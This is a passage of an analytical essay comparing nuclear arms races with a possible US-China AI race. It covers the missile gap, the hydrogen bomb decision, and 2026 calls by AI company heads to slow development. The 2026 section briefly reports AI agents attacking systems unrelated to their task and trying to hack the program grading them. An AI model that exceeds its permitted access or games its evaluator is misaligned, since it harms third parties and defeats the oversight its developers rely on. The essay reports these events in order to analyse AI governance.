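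Soviet secrecy made the error possible, and boasting made it worse. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. The American armed services also had budgets to defend. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, expected the Soviets to have about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50.

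The analysts also inferred what the Soviet Union would build from what they thought it wanted. In 1959 the majority calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need for deterrence and a pre-emptive attack. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and forecast a larger force. Anyone who estimates the size of secret Chinese AI projects from China's supposed ambitions could make the same mistake.

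Satellites did most to correct the error. The first fully successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, also told the West that Khrushchev was bluffing. The new, much better forecast was 75 to 125 Soviet launchers for mid-1963. A later estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, put the number at 105 to 120 in October 1963.

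The correction gave American officials a sounder basis for deciding what weapons to buy, and it exposed Khrushchev's bluff as the Berlin crisis neared its peak. This fits the deterrence model better than the spiral model, because it made the United States more confident in standing firm.

But the arms race continued, and the United States kept adding missiles although it now knew it was ahead. American analysts concluded in the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union was not trying to match American numbers but was far from willing to accept inferiority. McNamara later expected the Soviet Union to have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968 (*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*).

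The error may still have done harm, because American missile programmes begun during the scare may have been hard to stop afterwards. Satellites could show only what weapons the Soviet Union had, and the dispute over what it wanted went on.

### What do the United States and China want from AI?

Observers disagree about whether China's leaders are racing to superintelligence. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* called the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading, because Beijing prioritizes long-term development. MERICS, a German research institute, similarly contrasts American spending on superintelligence with China's effort to spread AI through its economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the United States as obsessed with the race to AGI.

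China set out its policy of wide AI adoption in an August 2025 plan called "AI Plus". The Chinese academic Gong Ke, in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, pointed out that the plan never mentions AGI. An essay in American Affairs suggests that China's leaders may sincerely believe that most of AI's benefits will come from using it widely, though Americans may suspect that China is making the best of being behind.

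Others think this reading is naive. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that Beijing is pursuing both AI adoption and AGI. It quotes the head of Alibaba, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese route to AGI through machines that learn by acting in the physical world. After Chinese companies released the powerful models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 in 2026, another article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories were not focused on frontier AI.

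None of this evidence settles what China's leaders want. Wu speaks for a company. A plan about adoption might leave out AGI whatever the government thought of it, and Gong added that Beijing understands AGI's importance. We would also expect China to build strong models whether or not it is pursuing AGI, since a country that wants to use AI everywhere needs good AI. It seems most likely that some Chinese companies are pursuing superintelligence, while the state cares mainly about growth but wants to keep the option of pursuing it too.

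American intentions are no easier to read from Beijing. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) gives two reasons why American companies keep their best models closed: security while they pursue AGI, and the technology's importance to the US military. Precautions that seem sensible to an American could look to a Chinese official like secret work on a decisive weapon, especially when the Trump administration talks of winning the race. Chinese companies publish their models, which might look more reassuring, but publishing also wins them users, so a state that wanted dominance could allow it too.

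Both governments acknowledged that people could lose control of AI when they signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which mentions problems of control among the risks. But signing required little of them, and the previous administration signed for the United States. President Trump has since rejected a slowdown.

### How much of the race would accurate beliefs remove?

If the spiral model is right, accurate beliefs could remove most of the race between the two states. Suppose they are in the assurance game in which each must be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back. If each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is hostile and will race regardless, neither can be more than 60 percent sure, so both race. Learning that the other is a security seeker removes this obstacle. They would still have to convince each other that they will act on what they have learned, but that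 is much easier.

If the deterrence model is right, accurate beliefs about a rival would do little to reduce racing. A state that discovers its rival is seeking dominance has more reason to race, and may start sooner. Accurate beliefs could still help prevent war, because an aggressor that knew how far it could push its rival without starting a war would be less likely to go further.

If China mainly wants wide adoption of AI, Americans would lose one of their strongest arguments for racing, but American companies would still compete with one another. They know their domestic rivals much better than they know Beijing, so misreading China can't explain that part of the race. An American government that wanted dominance for its own sake would also have no reason to stop.

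A correction can also come too late. If Americans were wrong in 2025 to think that China was racing to superintelligence, their own speed may since have persuaded China to try. Each side would then be right that the other was racing. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that war can occur even when both sides see each other accurately, and a race that began with a mistake can likewise continue after the mistake is gone. Each government would need to find out why the other was racing, because a state that races out of fear might stop in return for restraint it could verify, while one that wants dominance would use the agreement to get ahead.

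## Why did nuclear powers keep building weapons they knew could destroy them both?

The United States and the Soviet Union both came to know that a nuclear war would probably destroy them. They never fought one, but they kept building the weapons for decades. Knowing the danger did much more to keep them from using nuclear weapons than from building them.

Suppose an arsenal costs a state 2 to build, and a state with the only arsenal can force concessions worth 5 from its rival. (The numbers in this section's games are illustrative.)

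| Building | B: refrain | B: build |
|---|---|---|
| A: refrain | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A: build | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

The choice to build nuclear weapons is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. The payoffs don't include the damage a war would do, because storing weapons doesn't cause that damage. A more destructive weapon might even win larger concessions, which would make building more tempting.

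Once both states are armed, each has to decide whether to strike. Striking first destroys some of the rival's weapons, but the rest are enough for a terrible retaliation.

| Using | B: hold fire | B: strike |
|---|---|---|
| A: hold fire | 0, 0 | −100, −60 |
| A: strike | −60, −100 | −90, −90 |

This is an assurance game in which the states need little trust to hold fire. Each does better to hold fire if it is more than 14 percent sure that the other will also hold fire. If striking first could not weaken the rival's retaliation at all, neither state would have a reason to strike, even if its rival were about to attack.

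However, the weapons states build can change this second game. If new weapons let the side that struck first lose only 10 instead of 60, the required trust would rise from 14 to 50 percent.

### Stopping before the race began

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to open itself to inspection while its rival was still armed. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, which would have required the United States to disarm relying only on a promise. The talks failed over this disagreement and over whether a great power could veto penalties against itself.

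In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, says that before then the two governments had talked about arranging negotiations but never about what the bomb meant for them. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had made a Soviet bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

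Stalin expected the next great war in 20 or 30 years and did not think an American attack was close. In the meantime, he wanted to stop the United States from using its monopoly on the bomb to intimidate him. The physicist Niels Bohr had hoped that the powers would see the bomb as a common threat and cooperate against it. Holloway shared that hope when he began his research but came to doubt that Stalin would ever have seen the bomb that way.

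### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The US Atomic Energy Commission then asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, but no member would endorse it. The weapon would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and adding more deuterium, a cheap fuel, could make it even more powerful.

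Six of the eight members present wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the Super. They thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. They also argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from developing its own, and that if the Soviets ever used theirs, the large American stock of atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively. If they were right, a country without the Super would lose little to a rival that had it, so restraint was the better choice whatever the Soviet Union did.

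Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi proposed a pledge instead. The United States would invite other countries to join it in renouncing the weapon, and its own commitment would depend on the Soviet response. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reasoned differently. They told President Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building it. Their argument would hold in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but it did not address whether the Soviet Union would show restraint in return for an American pledge it could verify.

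On 31 January 1950, Truman met for seven minutes with the three officials he had appointed to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. He asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they said yes, he replied that there was no choice but to go ahead. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, retold the story in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the options he was given, but that someone should also have offered him the option of a ban on testing such bombs.

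The Atomic Energy Commission had told Truman that one bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the decision. Its memorandum is published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

A ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have avoided much of the difficulty that sank the Baruch Plan, because each side could have checked on the other without seeing its secrets, much as the great powers had counted one another's warships between the wars. No country could be sure its hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and the United States had recently detected the Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. But the chance to agree on a ban would disappear with the first successful test. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science, made this argument privately to Secretary of State Dean Acheson in 1952.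 By then the programme had too much momentum, and the United States exploded its first hydrogen device that November.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Russian archives show that American actions sped up the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* traces Soviet interest in the bomb to intelligence about American research. Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb and the American tests of 1952 and 1954 then made the work more urgent. Before the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test in August 1953, the United States knew nothing about the programme but assumed the Soviets were working as hard as they could.

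A state that speeds up its weapons programme when a rival does will not necessarily stop when the rival stops. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, so Acheson's doubts about setting an example look well founded. They are a weaker objection to the pledge Fermi and Rabi wanted, because Stalin would have had to give up only what the United States could see him giving up. Neither government raised the idea with the other, so nobody knows how he would have answered.

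The United States could probably have waited to see whether the Soviet Union would build a hydrogen bomb. The physicist Herbert York, whose case Bundy summarises, compared the two countries' tests and concluded that even if the Soviet Union had tested one first, the Americans could have caught up in time. They would have had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union in the meantime. The Soviet Union did not explode a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range until November 1955, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought no president could have survived the political damage if the Soviet Union had appeared to pull ahead.

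### Seventy thousand warheads

The American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet Union later built even more. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) puts the global peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986.

Part of the later growth came from putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. They were dangerous because they made it easier to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and destroying one in its silo takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything can destroy only 500. With three per missile, it can target all 1,000 by firing 667 and keep 333 in reserve. Missiles on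 submarines still made a disarming strike impossible, but multiple warheads moved the superpowers towards the version of the second game that requires more trust.

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost undefended against each other's missiles. Defences were dangerous because a state that could shoot down whatever missiles its rival had left after a first strike might be tempted to strike first, and the rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty is the best evidence that shared knowledge of mutual destruction could also limit what the superpowers built. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

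A companion agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone. Both countries kept adding warheads, even though the main American argument for them had been the need to overwhelm Soviet defences, which the treaty had just restricted.

### Why they did not stop at enough

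One explanation is that neither side believed the stalemate would last. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that states keep competing because better sensors and more accurate missiles could one day make a rival's retaliatory forces vulnerable. Brendan Rittenhouse Green finds in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders in the 1970s kept looking for an advantage even while they negotiated arms limits. If they are right, the superpowers knew what a war would do, and each kept building to avoid being the only one vulnerable.

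Domestic interests also mattered. The scientists and politicians who wanted the hydrogen bomb lobbied hard for it, while the General Advisory Committee kept its advice secret as instructed. Truman decided before the public could debate it. Supporters of the bomb later held Oppenheimer's opposition against him at a hearing on his security clearance. The hearing's chairman, Gordon Gray, dismissed that charge but still thought that advisers on such matters should be convinced that the country needed the strongest possible offensive weapons. Bundy observed that President Eisenhower would have failed that test.

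Leaders also misread their rivals, as the Americans did over the missile gap. Franklin Roosevelt approved the first atomic bomb project partly because he feared a German bomb, which Germany was not seriously trying to build. By the time the truth came out, the United States had the bomb and Stalin wanted one too.

Accurate beliefs about a rival would have removed only the last of these causes. I think the search for advantage best explains why the competition lasted so long, because the two sides kept competing after satellites had corrected the worst errors. It explains the size of the arsenals less well. Tens of thousands of warheads are easier to understand if each armed service was also competing for its share of the budget.

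### Saying it aloud

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both governments already believed this, but each had reason to wonder whether the other did. A leader who suspects that a rival thinks it could win has to worry about a surprise attack. The two men tried to make their shared belief common knowledge by stating it publicly.

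Aumann's objection to promises also applies here. In the second game above, a state planning to strike would still want its rival to hold fire, so it would sign the same sentence. The sentence also covers only the use of nuclear weapons, so a government could believe it and still order more missiles to keep its rival convinced of it.

The number of warheads peaked the year after the declaration and then fell steeply. Kristensen and colleagues date most of the reduction to the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and there was much less to gain from having the larger arsenal. The superpowers had also signed treaties with intrusive inspections in 1987 and 1991. The declaration may have made those treaties easier to negotiate, but the timing can't show how much it contributed.

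In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," but this time no reduction followed. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, so the increase began before the 2022 statement and continued after it. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI counted about 9,745 such warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total of about 12,187 is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads.

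New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while they negotiated. In the February podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. By December there were still no negotiations.

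On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and again repeated the 1985 sentence. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reduction talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. It has about 620 warheads, while Russia has 5,420 and the United States has 5,042. The three leaders can agree that nobody would win a nuclear war and still disagree about who should stop building first.

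### How far the comparison with AI goes

Truman's question has a parallel in AI. People who argue that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does often rely on evidence that it can. That evidence doesn't show whether China would build it if the United States verifiably held back. In 1950, nobody tried to answer the equivalent question about the Soviet Union.

The most important difference is the one in Hunter Ash's argument, that building advanced AI might itself cause the catastrophe. The danger then belongs in the first game as well as the second. Suppose that building by either side brings an expected loss of 4 to both:

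| Building something that may escape control | B: refrain | B: build |
|---|---|---|
| A: refrain | 0, 0 | −9, −1 |
| A: build | −1, −9 | −6, −6 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side should refrain if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other will. Shared knowledge of the danger could therefore do more to stop states from building superintelligence than it did to stop them from building bombs. But this holds only for systems that are dangerous merely to build. A state that expects to keep control of its AI faces the payoffs in the first table again and may see the technology as another source of advantage.

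AI is also much harder to give up. The General Advisory Committee pointed out that the hydrogen bomb had no known or foreseen civilian use, so a country that renounced it would lose nothing economically. AI companies sell their systems to millions of customers, and the same research may produce medicines and weapons. Those companies are private and compete with firms at home and abroad. Truman could have stopped the American hydrogen bomb with one order to a government agency, but a president who wanted to stop an AI race would have to restrain several companies with their own investors and lobbyists. However, a government can pass laws that bind all the companies in its territory, while nobody could impose such laws on the two superpowers.

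AI models are also harder to count than nuclear weapons. Other countries could detect a hydrogen bomb test from far away, but a company can train and test a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing. It can also copy the finished model, whereas each new warhead has to be built. Soviet spies obtained early American ideas for the hydrogen bomb, but Soviet scientists then spent years on a version of that design that never worked. Someone who stole a trained AI model, by contrast, would have a working system as soon as they had the computers to run it.

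Those computers are the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear arsenal, because large data centers are visible and need specialized chips. But control of a scarce material may not last. In December 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. Within a year the Soviet Union had found large uranium deposits in its occupation zone in Germany.

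## What happened in 2026 when rival AI developers agreed in public on the risk?

In September 2026 the leaders of four rival AI companies said in public, within nine hours of one another, that AI development should slow down. In 1950, by contrast, neither the American nor the Soviet government asked whether the other would give up the hydrogen bomb if both did. The second half of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a real test of what rivals do once they share a belief about AI risk, but the test is short, and some of the most powerful people involved never shared the belief.

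### A letter, an essay and three replies

In July, employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories warned that these companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

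John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A researcher who had worried privately could now see that more than a thousand others were worried too, and could assume that those people had seen the same list. But only the possible need for coordination became common knowledge. The statement included no numerical estimate of the danger, and the signatories who commented did so in a personal capacity.

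On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of a leading company, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the internet.

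He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

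Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

By that evening each of the four knew what the others had said and knew that the others knew it. But they had agreed on much less than the headlines suggested. In the replies that Berkowitz quotes, nobody says how likely a catastrophe is, how much development should slow or for how long.

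### The answer from Washington

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI "czar" until March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers, replied late the same night. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the ones at the frontier, but to stop asking for anything in return. The companies wanted protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sacks accusing them of wanting the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure already gave them enough reason to be careful.

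President Trump rejected the slowdown on 13 September. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that Trump had dismissed fears of extinction three days earlier.

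On 15 September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, questioned whether the companies were sincere in seeking both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, as Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. On 21 September a lawsuit claimed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI had already coordinated illegally to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers. AP reported the lawsuit nine days after the endorsements, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

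Eight days after that, the same four companies joined Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists what the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

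- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and that keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The companies that signed already had several of its measures in place (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

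None of the four measures limits how fast anyone develops AI, so a company could adopt them all and still race. Good controls might make the race less dangerous, though. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Also in September, while hosting a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in his November essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack and give both the same evidence when something goes wrong, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.

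### What the companies did next

Anthropic did the most. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators and had paused some model launches. It had also put off pretraining its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if necessary. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

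The 14-day wait may matter more than the better-known training delay, which has an estimated gain of only two to three days. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, maintaining the 14-day wait while AI accelerates its own development would have a larger effect. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and Lifland also estimates its effect.

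| Wait before a new model may help to improve later ones | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

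OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic, and that it would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. On the day of the accord, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post believed that safety problems had since slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay. If so, OpenAI had to slow down, which is weaker evidence of its willingness to hold back than a voluntary slowdown would be.

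Google, Meta and SpaceXAI signed the accord, but none of them seems to have announced a delay like Anthropic's, even though Meta had disclosed its own testing incident in August. Chinese developers, who had released powerful models earlier in the year, made no comparable call. The day after the endorsements, Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar moment.

### Could American companies slow down enough by themselves?

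Amodei wrote in his September essay that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. In November he said that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But he had also written in September that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, so by his own figures the present lead would usually allow less time than he hoped for.

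The United States' lead over China could grow. Amodei wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States has ways to restrain China other than racing.

Lifland thinks the gap is far too wide for that. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He criticises Amodei for mentioning international coordination only sparingly in November and for seeming to imply that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible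 and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Both men fear losing to China and losing control of AI. They disagree most about how long the safety work will take. If a few extra months were enough, the American companies could get them without China's help, but they could not get ten years. This disagreement is easy to miss when everybody endorses "pacing", and more evidence about alignment could narrow it.

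### Why so little slowing?

Many people called for restraint in 2026, but few practised much of it. The explanations in earlier sections all fit this pattern, but they differ in what else we should expect to see.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No assurance about rivals | Developers hold back further when a rule binds everyone or when they can see rivals holding back |
| Different values | Some developers keep racing even with that assurance |
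| Legal barriers | Companies act alone but avoid agreeing on speed |
| Actors who do not share the belief | Believers offer restraint, and others block it or ignore it |
| Protection of incumbents | Companies seek rules that burden competitors and avoid costs themselves |

The best evidence for the **assurance** explanation is that Anthropic took on a 14-day wait by itself while proposing 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. It may simply have wanted to start small, but a developer worried about rivals would make the same choice. Lawfare quotes another such offer from a market-leading company, which expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably do so.

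Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But his explanation, that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage, fits an assurance game equally well. We can't tell from the companies' offers which game they are in, because Aumann's objection to promises applies to those offers too. We would have to see what a company did once it was sure its rivals were holding back, and no company was in that position in 2026.

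Anthropic delayed without waiting for anyone, which may count against this explanation, but how strongly depends on how much the company gave up. If Lifland's estimate is closer to the truth than Amodei's description of six weeks as very substantial, Anthropic gave up little, and a company that only wanted to look careful could have done the same. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could show rivals whether the pause was real, if Anthropic lets them report what they see.

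**Values.** The companies still wanted to win. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". At the signing of the accord, Amodei repeated Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins and added that they could "win safe", according to webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Leaders might talk this way whether they thought winning was worth the risk or would gladly stop if everyone else did.

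Some apparent differences in values are again differences in belief. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near sufficient, and worries that by leading, Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Developers may also disagree about who is safest. Another of StanislavKrym's commenters suggests that Anthropic might put the chance of a good outcome at 80 percent if it moves quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival does. Tan's saviour premium would then give Anthropic a reason not to stop alone.

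The companies faced a real legal risk. A year earlier, Felstead (2025) had warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies from clearly beneficial safety cooperation, and the September lawsuit showed that even public statements could end up in court. Sacks told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "to agree not to build it", but that was exactly the kind of agreement for which they wanted legal protection.

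But the law doesn't stop companies from slowing down on their own, so it can't explain why most of them didn't. It also didn't keep the six signatories from agreeing to meet about safety standards. It probably matters most for agreements on speed, which look more like an ordinary cartel restricting output.

**Disbelief in the risk** is the explanation with the clearest support, because Trump said outright that the feared events would not happen. The events of 2026 therefore don't show what happens when everyone knows the risk. Four companies' leaders endorsed slowing down, but Trump thought their fears were unfounded, and their Chinese competitors had said nothing similar.

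Because Trump dismissed the risk, it is harder to say what he would have done if he had believed them. His other argument, that the winner of the AI race wins everything, doesn't depend on AI being safe. If he had accepted the danger but still held that view, he might have looked for a deal with Beijing, or raced just as hard while demanding better safeguards.

Critics across the political spectrum suspected the companies of protecting themselves. In August, Amodei responded to talk of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, by saying that Anthropic tried very hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune, 2026). In October, the Trump administration described the companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.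 Hanley and Rao, who are not allies of the administration, called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and proposed another way to organise safety talks.

Sacks wrote that if the companies did not slow down voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's delay counts against that charge, at least if the delay was costly. So does its stance on liability. Sacks had objected that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability, but Amodei wrote in November that regulation should not weaken liability and that complying with it should not shield anyone from lawsuits. A waiting period that applies only to models advancing the frontier also burdens the leaders more than the companies behind them.

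The timing counts less in Anthropic's favor. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion, so the announcement could no longer lower the share price in that sale. Martin notes that AI stocks had fallen in the week after the September calls. A company can also be sincere about the danger and still benefit from the remedy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that coordinate their speed can settle on an arrangement that suits them better than it suits the public.

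Congress could make the next test more informative by letting companies agree on a maximum speed of development, and nothing else, with evaluators inside each company to report violations. If the companies then slowed down, the law and the lack of assurance that rivals would also slow down had probably kept them from doing so earlier. If they still found reasons to race, despite having permission to slow down together and seeing their rivals comply, the critics would have a much stronger case, and so would anyone who thinks the companies want the prize more than they fear the danger.
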